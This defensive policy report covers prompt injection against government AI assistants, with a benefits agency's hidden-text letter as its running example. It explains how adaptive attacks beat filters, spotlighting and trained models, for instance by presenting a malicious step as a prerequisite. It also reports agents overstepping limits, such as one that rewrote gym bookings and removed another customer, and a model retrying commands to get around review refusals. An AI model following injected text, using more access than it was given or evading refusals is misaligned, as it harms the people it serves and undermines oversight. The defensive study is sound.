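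### Short-lived credentials and fresh decisions

An agent cannot touch a security key, and since September 2026 the manual's multi-factor controls for staff have referred to "human users". Agents prove their identity with cryptographic keys or tokens instead. Anyone who copies a long-lived key from a settings file can use it until somebody notices and changes it. ISM-2141 recommends that applications use short-lived credentials, issued as needed, and ISM-2143 recommends that they not share credentials with one another.

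For the benefits letter, the agency's software could issue a credential that opens one case file and expires after ten minutes, or when the task finishes if that is sooner. The software should attach the credential to the tool call itself and keep it out of the context window, so that no injected instruction can make the model repeat it. The expiry makes the credential useless to someone who steals it the next day. But an instruction in the letter takes effect while the credential is still valid, so only the restriction to one file limits the damage.

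OAuth credentials held by an outside application remain valid after the user's password changes. If an agency responds to a suspected compromise only by resetting a caseworker's password, an outside assistant may keep reading the mailbox. ISM-2148 therefore recommends revoking active sessions and tokens as well.

Access decisions can also become outdated. The May guidance describes another hypothetical organisation, whose agent sorts customer support tickets and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisation, which the attacker uses to reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. From there the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

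The five countries' agencies recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges and sending each request to a central policy decision point, a service that checks the identity and permissions behind the request before allowing it. This service can refuse requests for the 39,999 files outside the task, but it cannot detect whether the caseworker's question or the claimant's hidden paragraph prompted a request for the one permitted file.

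Assistants that search a copy of an agency's documents may apply out-of-date permissions. Microsoft tested ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise in May 2026 and reported that their synchronising connectors apply SharePoint permissions as of the last synchronisation. If a caseworker changes teams in the morning and the last synchronisation was overnight, the assistant may still show the old team's files. Microsoft sells a competing product and chose the tests, but a buyer can check the result by removing a test user's access and repeating a search.

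### How common excessive permissions are

Independent researchers have measured excessive permissions in agents' tools and skills, though not in government assistants. *SkillScope* (2026) tested publicly available agent skills with 16,743 user tasks built to exercise them. In 7,033 of these tasks, or 42 percent, the agent did more than the task required. It took unnecessary actions in 55 percent of those cases and collected unnecessary data in the rest. Agencies that allow only a few vetted skills should do better, but productivity tools, which an office is likely to want, were among the worst categories.

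Agents also often choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents also switched to more powerful tools after a weaker one failed temporarily, which is worrying for an office where systems regularly time out. The experiments used simulated tools and tasks that a weaker tool could always complete, so the rates in real work may differ. *FORTIS* (2026) found similar tendencies across different families of models under ordinary conditions, without an attacker. Telling an agent to prefer the weaker tool is therefore a poor substitute for removing the stronger one.

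Excessive permissions were common long before assistants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, which found that 99.8 percent had more privileges than they needed. In one vendor's study of cloud systems, accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. The excess persists because most people never use their extra permissions, so nobody notices them. An assistant that follows an injected instruction may be the first to use them.

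Vendors' figures for assistants are larger and harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports a finding by the security company Concentric AI, based on data from its own customers, that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The figure does not show how many of those records the users had no need to see, which an agency would want to know.

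### Mistakes without an attacker

The same limits also contain damage when there is no attack. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its explanation of these controls that an AI application with too much power can do damage "regardless of the cause of the malfunction".

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes in Australia. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Gym customers have no right to remove each other from a waiting list, so a booking system that checked each request against the customer's own permissions would have refused the removal, whatever the assistant's reasons. An AI agent told to clear a benefits backlog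 could take similar shortcuts with other people's claims.

A fault in the assistant's software can remove one of the limits. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot Chat processed messages in users' drafts and sent items despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft blamed a code error, which it fixed, and said that nobody had seen anything they were not already authorised to see. Copilot's own code was supposed to enforce the labels, so the error removed that restriction on the assistant, but the restriction on users held because the mail system separately controlled who could open each mailbox. An agency should therefore have the case system enforce the one-file limit, so that a bug in the assistant cannot remove it.

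## Filters, markers and training against injected instructions

Restricting an assistant to one case file limits what an injected instruction can steal, but the white paragraph in the claimant's letter can still cause a false summary. To prevent that, the agency has to keep the paragraph away from the model, get the model to ignore it, or catch the false summary before the caseworker relies on it. Developers offer filters, markers and specially trained models for this. Many of these defences scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests and then failed against more determined attackers.

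### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The usual way to test a defence is to run a published collection of injections against it and count how many succeed. A defence can do well on such a test because its developers had already seen those attacks or similar ones. An adaptive attacker knows something about the defence and changes the attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. The rest address prompt injection, at least in part. The researchers used four kinds of attacker:

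- a program that used the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help
- an LLM that received a score for each attempt and learned from it
- a search program that kept the most promising attempts and had an LLM vary them
- more than 500 people in an online competition

Researchers tested each defence with the attack they expected to work best against it. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. People were the most effective attackers. In a subset of the tests, a search program succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

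These attackers had advantages that a claimant would lack, including plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's own confidence score after each attempt. The researchers tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort it took, so their success rates do not estimate how often a hostile letter would work. They do show that a near-zero score on a fixed test is almost no evidence that a defence would stop a capable attacker. Commercial bias is unlikely to explain the result, since several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind and one of the filters they defeated was Google's.

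### Blocking known phrases and hidden text

The simplest filter compares a document with a list of phrases common in injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and blocks or removes any match. It needs little computing power and always gives the same result for the same text. It fails when the attacker uses a synonym, another language or an encoding, as in the demonstration against Grok. It also blocks harmless documents, such as a staff bulletin that warns about prompt injection and quotes an example.

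Looking for hidden text works better than looking for particular words. Software can extract the characters from a PDF, run optical character recognition on a picture of the same page, and compare the results. A paragraph that appears only in the extracted characters is probably invisible to the caseworker. This check would catch the white paragraph however the claimant phrased it, but it would miss an instruction in ordinary black type. Some hidden text is innocent, such as a description of an image for blind readers, so the software should show the passage to the caseworker instead of automatically rejecting the letter.

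### Classifiers

A classifier scores how much a passage resembles an injection, and the software blocks any passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers train the classifier on examples of injections and ordinary text, so it can recognise attacks that are not on any list.

Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. Their search attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71 percent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One presented deleting a file as a routine step under company policy. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way. Real letters and emails often contain requests, and a classifier given only the document has little basis for identifying the legitimate ones. If the agency lowers the threshold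 to catch subtler attacks, the filter will also block more legitimate mail.

Two other defences in the study check how a document affects a model. Data Sentinel gives a model the document and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model does not repeat the word, the document has probably redirected it. The researchers got past this check every time with text that redefined the terms of the assigned task without openly replacing it.

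MELON runs an agent twice, first on the user's request and then on a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. If the same tool call appears both times, it probably came from the tool output and not from the user. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked and could write text that had different effects in the two runs. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect a false summary.

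### Why most alerts are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a department's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents a month, 10 of which contain injections, and its classifier detects 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless documents. Each month, the classifier would flag about 5,000 harmless documents and 9 or 10 injections.

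| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 or 10 | About 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | About 994,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

About 0.2 percent of the alerts are real (9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000)). At five minutes per alert, checking them would take more than 400 hours a month. An analyst who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

Better detection hardly changes this, because even a perfect detection rate would catch only one more document every two months on average. Reducing false alarms matters much more. A false alarm rate of 0.01 percent would produce about 100 false alarms a month, and about 9 percent of alerts would be real.

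The agency can also reduce the work each false alarm creates. If the software returns a flagged letter to the caseworker to read without the assistant, a false alarm takes a few minutes of ordinary work, and only one letter in 200 needs this. Analysts can then concentrate on flagged documents that show a second sign of trouble, such as hidden text or an unexpected tool call.

The 95 percent detection rate is the least reliable number in the example. If attackers learned to get past the classifier nine times out of ten, the department would still get 5,000 false alarms a month, along with about one real alert.

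### Perplexity checks

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. Then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and random characters have very high perplexity.

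ISM-1924 recommends that applications evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of user prompts to detect adversarial suffixes, strings that a program finds by trial and error and adds to a request to change the model's behaviour. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries to produce a 20-token suffix. The program selects strings for their effect, not their readability, so the result is often gibberish. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2025 changes* (2025) extended the control from LLM applications to all generative AI, and added unintended behaviour to the sensitive or harmful content it already covered.

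Measuring perplexity sentence by sentence is important because a short run of gibberish barely raises the perplexity of a long document. Suppose a letter has 980 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole letter is only about 22, which nobody would notice, but the last sentence would stand out if measured separately.

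But the white paragraph is fluent prose, so its perplexity is about the same as the rest of the letter's. The attacks that got past the classifiers were often fluent too. Misspellings, reference numbers, poor scans and languages that the measuring model handles badly all raise perplexity. A benefits agency that blocked letters for high perplexity would mostly block letters from people who find writing difficult.

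ISM-1924 also refers only to user prompts. In the benefits-letter example, the user prompt is the caseworker's ordinary request for a summary. An agency that wants any protection from indirect injection has to check the documents too.

### Marking outside text as data

Developers can put markers around a document and add a line to the system prompt telling the model to treat everything between them as material to work on. Keegan Hines and colleagues published one such method, called spotlighting, in 2024. In March 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* listed it among Microsoft's defences, alongside a classifier. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so that the model reads the request last.

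The software should choose an unpredictable marker for each document. Otherwise, an attacker could write a false end marker inside the document to make the text after it appear to be outside. Unpredictable markers prevent this, but the model can still follow an instruction that it correctly identifies as part of the document.

Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, but the adaptive search attack had success rates above 95 percent against both methods. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. One effective approach was to describe the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against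 this, because the attack uses that request to justify the malicious action.

Markers do little to stop a capable attacker, but the agency should keep them because they take almost no effort to add and other software can use them to tell which passages came from outside.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Vendors also train models to give some instructions priority over others. In the usual ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, the system prompt comes first, the user's request comes second, and text from documents and tools has no authority. Training presents the model with conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. When this training works, the model reads the white paragraph, ignores the instruction in it and may mention it to the caseworker.

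Early versions of these defenses relied on fixed collections of attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, reportedly succeeded 2 percent of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96 percent of the time. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case they tested, usually because the attacker's text imitated a system message, which exploits the same role confusion as ordinary injections.

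In earlier research on image recognition, training produced real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI now similarly trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red was developed through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other.

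OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in internal tests, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor. The rate of successful attacks therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. When users tried to override the developer's instructions directly, the model resisted 99.99 percent of attempts. However, GPT-Red was involved in both the training and the tests, so an attacker with a different style might succeed more often.

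Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could be misled by false statements, because the ranking applies only to instructions. If the claimant falsely writes in black type that the payslips went to the agency last Tuesday, the model might repeat this as fact unless the system prompt tells it to check the case file.

### Output filters

An output filter checks what the model has produced before anyone sees it or any tool acts on it. It can remove outside links, hide anything that looks like a bank account number, or stop a tool call. Its advantage over an input filter is that the harmful output may be obvious even when the injection was subtle. For example, an email that sends a claimant's address to an unknown recipient is suspicious whatever caused it.

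These filters fail when the output takes a form nobody anticipated, like the links in EchoLeak. An attacker can also have the model encode or split the data so it no longer matches the filter's pattern. The filters also miss false summaries, which contain nothing for them to match.

Some vendors have a second model judge proposed actions. Anthropic's "auto mode" for its agents combines "probes" that inspect tool results for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. OpenAI's equivalent for commands is Auto-review. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3 percent it exploited gaps in a deliberately poor configuration. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. The test involved no attacker, but an injected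 instruction could encourage the same persistence, so the software should stop an agent after a few refusals.

### Results for models released in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than those of a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in one attempt and 63 percent of the time within 100 attempts. That benchmark differs from the current ones, but later models also improved in side-by-side tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that, without added safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 31.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70 percent of the time against Opus 5.

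The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that worked with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. For the benchmark, it selected about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the attacker's goals include stealing or deleting data and making payments.

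The table gives results from September 2026. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Did the attacks adapt? | Model and protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | No, a fixed collection | Claude Fable 5.1 without injection-specific safeguards | 0.1% in one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
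| Gray Swan benchmark | No, a fixed collection | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 8.5% within 15 |
| Browser tasks, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | No, testers wrote them against an older Claude model | Claude Fable 5.1 without safeguards | 2.64% of attempts |
| Browser tasks, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | No, testers wrote them against an older Claude model | Claude Fable 5.1 with auto mode | None |
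| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Partly, the attacker trained on the same scenarios | Claude Opus 5 without probes | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | Partly, with longer training | Claude Opus 5 without probes | 90.93% of attempts, all 40 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | Partly, with longer training | Claude Opus 5 with probes | 18.21% of attempts, all 40 scenarios |

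The two coding results without probes are for the same model and tasks. The success rate rose from under 3 percent to over 90 percent only because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because a real attacker would not know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts unnoticed. That is fair for a stranger sending one email, but someone attacking a benefits agency could guess the task fairly accurately, because the agency receives the same kind of letter every day and gives its staff the same assistant to summarise it. The attacker could also practise on a similar commercial product.

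The coding figures for Opus 5 also include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes requests to that model when a separate classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests sent to Opus 5. In the test with the stronger attacker, some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 2,826 requests it answered directly in the same test, and all the successful attacks on it were on requests passed to Opus 4.8. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier selected which requests it answered. Given these results, an agency should ask which models can answer in place of the one it is buying.

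Scores also change when the set of attacks changes. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, after Gray Swan had updated the benchmark, the figures were 4.8 and 27.0 percent.

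Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94 percent) than against Sol (3.77 percent). On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, however, attacks succeeded against Luna 43.9 percent of the time, more than twice the rate for Sol. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on that benchmark but much better in the adaptive coding tests.

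A model's resistance to injected instructions also varies by task, but the pattern differs between tests. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time. Fable 5.1 was also weakest at screen operation on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in Anthropic's adaptive tests it did far better at screen operation than at coding. An agency cannot safely infer from any of these results how a model will handle claimants' letters. The tests also concentrate on harmful actions, so they are poor evidence about false summaries.

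Some vendors have published much less. In June 2026, VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, and only one score against known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's September results are more detailed. An agency should ask every vendor how many attempts were made, which safeguards were in use and whether the attacker could adapt, because a success rate is hard to interpret without this information.

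### What ISM-2158 asks for

ISM-2158 is the control in the Australian Signals Directorate's manual that deals most directly with injected text. It applies to external content that agentic AI applications retrieve and combines several requirements, some much harder to meet than others.

| Requirement | What can meet it | Can the agency demonstrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly delimit the content from system instructions | Markers | Yes, by inspecting the context window |
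| Validate and sanitise it like other untrusted input | Phrase filters, classifiers and removal of hidden text | Yes, but not that they catch every injection |
| Keep treating it as untrusted, even after those steps | Software that records where each passage came from | Yes, if the record also follows the text into summaries and stored memory |
| Prevent it from changing access controls, tool permissions or human approval requirements | Ordinary software outside the model | Yes |
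| Prevent it from modifying or overriding system instructions | The model's own resistance | No |

The control also prohibits external content from overriding security policies. An agency can guarantee this for a policy that software enforces, such as a block on outside email, but not for one that exists only as a sentence in the system prompt.

The last row is the difficult one. In the benefits agency, the system prompt might tell the model to report each letter's contents accurately. If the model follows the white paragraph, external content has overridden a system instruction, which ISM-2158 is supposed to prevent. Markers, filters and training make this less likely, but none can rule it out. Schneier on Security also considers prevention impossible in general but acknowledges rapid progress in specific cases. An agency that has bought a filter and added markers should therefore record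 this part of the control as partly met, along with the attack success rate it has measured.

Read literally, the control also omits the simplest deployment, a chat tool that summarises a letter uploaded by a caseworker. The tool is not an agent, and it did not retrieve the letter. The agency should apply the control anyway, because the risk of a false summary is the same.

### The case for keeping them as one layer

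Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences but still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most attacks found so far, both in court filings and on the public web, are unsophisticated. A phrase filter and a check for hidden text would probably catch many of them.

These defences also offer some protection against false summaries, which permissions and blocked links cannot prevent. If the caseworker does not check the case file, the filters and the model's resistance may be the only safeguards against a wrong decision caused by the claimant's hidden paragraph.

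Layers can also reinforce each other. Anthropic's probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent. In the browser tests, auto mode reduced the rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64 percent to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a similar result for Opus 5 in July, with no successes in 129 scenarios. Zero successes in the 1,100 attempts of the September test is encouraging. But even if those attempts had all been independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The attacks were also written for an older model, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

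The layers' failure rates should not be multiplied together, because an attack that beats one layer may have a better chance of beating the next. Against Opus 5, the probes stopped about 80 percent of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted far more attacks without the probes, they stopped about 19 percent, reducing the attack success rate from 19.47 to 15.76 percent. One explanation is that the attacks subtle enough to succeed against the more resistant model were also the ones the probes tended to miss. An agency should therefore test its filter and model together, using attacks that have already beaten the model.

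The main danger is that the agency will see a good score and give the assistant more access. A filter that stops four attacks in five is well worth having on an assistant that can only summarise letters. But if the agency relies on the same filter to protect a tool that changes claimants' bank details, an attack that gets through could redirect a claimant's payments.

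## System designs and human approval that limit what an injection can do

An agency that expects some injections to get past its filters can build the assistant so that a model following an injected instruction still cannot move money or send out a case file. This requires deterministic safeguards outside the model, such as restricting the assistant to one case file. More ambitious designs keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do, and require a person to approve some of the remaining actions.

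### How CaMeL works

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "email-summary-1", and the privileged model can have the software display an answer without seeing its contents.

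*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in Willison's pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so that the assistant sends the document to the attacker even though it follows the correct plan.

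CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. It has four parts:

- The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that sets out every step.
- The quarantined model extracts or summarises information from outside text when the program calls for it.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags, so an address taken from an email is as untrusted as the email.
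- A policy, also ordinary software, checks the tool, the details of the call and their tags before each tool call, and allows or denies it.

A policy might allow the assistant to send an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise require the user's approval. The tags that record who may read the data can also stop the assistant from sending a claimant's medical details to a known address whose owner has no right to see them.

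CaMeL is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query that anyone has built for LLMs. The program is complete before any outside text arrives, just as a database parses a command before inserting a value such as a surname. But a value can do more damage in CaMeL than a surname can in a query, because it can determine where a document is sent. The tags and policies are meant to control this.

The design could also help an agency protect personal data. The planning model has to be capable, but it receives only the request. The agency could therefore rent a powerful model to write the plans and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the letters. Staff would still have to keep personal details out of their requests.

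### The benefits letter under CaMeL

Suppose the caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the claimant's letter, check the case file for payslips and email the claimant a reminder if there are none.

1. The planning model reads this request, but not the letter, and writes a program with those steps. The program takes the claimant's email address from the agency's records.
2. The interpreter opens the letter and tags its text as coming from an outsider.
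3. The quarantined model reads the letter, including the white paragraph, and writes a summary. It follows the hidden instruction and reports that the payslips have arrived.
4. The interpreter searches the case file for documents that staff have registered as payslips, and finds none. The letter cannot affect this search.
5. The program reaches the reminder. The policy confirms that the address comes from the agency's records and the wording from a standard template, and the interpreter sends the email.
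6. The caseworker sees a summary that lists the payslips as received, beside a search result that shows none.

The hidden paragraph has still produced a false summary, but the separate search gives the caseworker a reason to doubt it. If the quarantined model had read the letter and the search results together, the paragraph could have distorted its account of both. The search would also be less reliable if it counted any email that mentioned payslips, because the claimant could have written one.

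An injected request for other people's records would fail, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no step that retrieves them. If the program had taken the email address for the reminder from the letter, the injection could have changed the address, but the policy would have blocked the email or asked the caseworker about it.

### Test results and later criticism

The CaMeL researchers claim to have effectively solved AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, but acknowledge that prompt injection in general remains unsolved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or tool filtering, which removes tools the task should not need, though CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks.

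*AutoDojo* (2026), a separate test, suggests that task completion depends heavily on the model. Across five models with CaMeL, attacks seem to have succeeded no more than 1.8 percent of the time, even when the benchmark generated new ones. But the models appear to have completed only about 26 to 53 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, completed the fewest, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed the most. Planning a whole task in advance is difficult, so CaMeL should become more useful as models get better at writing code. An agency would need to measure the completion rate on its own tasks, because staff will look for another tool if the secure one fails half the time.

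CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change the plan, but attackers can sometimes succeed without changing it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, because the planning model had to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. An attacker can display false information that sends the agent down a branch intended for another situation, which the paper calls "branch steering". In the benefits agency, a plan might close a review if the letter reports that the claimant has found work. A forged letter could trigger that branch without containing any instruction.

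Systems with several agents have another weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a database. The agent that searches the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted. But the coordinator then passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model reads it as part of its request and sends private information to the attacker. Each agent has its own CaMeL protection, but the agents do not pass on the tags that record each value's source. An agency that uses one agent to read letters and another to make payments therefore has to send those tags along with the values.

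CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as this one, adapted here to benefits:

Always (the agent changes bank details ⇒ the claimant has already confirmed the change)

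Here, the symbol ⇒ means that the change may happen only if the confirmation has come first. If any path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The method can also enforce rules that something must eventually happen, such as that the agent must close every review it opens or pass it to a person. CaMeL has no natural way to express such rules. The new check treats loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

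Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this, and the poor results of user-written permission policies support his view. A government agency is better placed than most users because it already has written rules about who may change a payment or see a medical record. Its security staff and developers could turn those rules into one set of policies for everybody.

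### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one version of a more general approach. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns that follow the same principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for particular jobs.

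| Pattern | What it permits | What it forbids | A government task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions | The model reading the results of those actions | A website chatbot that directs people to the right form |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls, then reads their results | Outside text adding a tool call to the list | Emailing an official's diary to a manager |
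| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the models read the others | Sorting job applications or consultation responses |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles outside text by name only, while a second model reads it | The planner reading outside text, or the reader using tools | Finding information in a mailbox and drafting a reply |
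| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that can call tools and other models | Outside text changing the program | Checking a letter against a case file |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a query, and software deletes the request before the model writes the answer | The original wording of the request affecting the answer | Answering the public's questions from official leaflets |

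The first five patterns deal mainly with text from documents and tools. Context minimisation protects against the person typing the request, who may be malicious or have pasted text from a website without reading it properly. It is more useful for a public chatbot than for an internal assistant.

Map-reduce deserves more attention from governments because much of their work is reading many similar documents. Suppose a department receives 10,000 responses to a consultation. If one model reads them in large batches, a hidden instruction in a single response could change how the model counts hundreds of others. With map-reduce, a fresh model reads each response and returns only "support", "oppose" or "unclear", and ordinary software adds up the answers. The hidden instruction can then affect only how its own response is counted. If the same method is used to score job applications, a candidate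 can still inflate their own score but cannot lower a rival's.

The plan-then-execute pattern offers weaker protection if the plan names the tools but leaves the details open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. In the diary example, the plan fixes the email's recipient, but an injection in a calendar entry can still rewrite the body.

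A similar separation can keep records away from the model when users ask questions about a database. The model writes a query and the code for a chart, and ordinary software runs both, so an injection in a record never reaches the model. However, the model also cannot use the results to detect that its query answered the wrong question. This design is therefore better suited to an analyst who can check the query than to a minister's office that wants a quick figure.

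Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining these patterns. For the claimant's letter, an agency could use a fixed program for the overall task and restrict the quarantined model to specific answers, such as whether the letter reports a change of address.

### Designs in real products

Google has put related ideas into its Chrome browser, which has an agent that can click and type on websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that examines each proposed action and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but none of the web page's unfiltered content, so the page cannot give it instructions directly. Google took part of the idea from CaMeL, and Google Cloud describes the same critic in its material for organisations.

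Chrome's design gives weaker guarantees than CaMeL's because the planning model still reads the web pages and the critic is itself a model that can make mistakes. But some of Chrome's other safeguards are deterministic. Software allows a web address written by the agent's model only if the address is already publicly known, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in the address. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracked only the second list.

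Microsoft's approach is closer to CaMeL. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, a system for the company's Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and automatically carries those labels through tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the research behind it, also describes ways to hide selected information from the model.

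Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes an attack on coding assistants. An outsider posts a request on a public software project, asking for information from a private project to be included in a public comment. An assistant with access to both projects might comply. If the data is labeled as private, software can block it from being posted publicly, however the outsider words the request.

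FIDES can help agencies that build their own assistants, but agencies should not assume that Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same protection. They should ask the vendor of any ready-made product whether software tracks the source of each value and what that software blocks.

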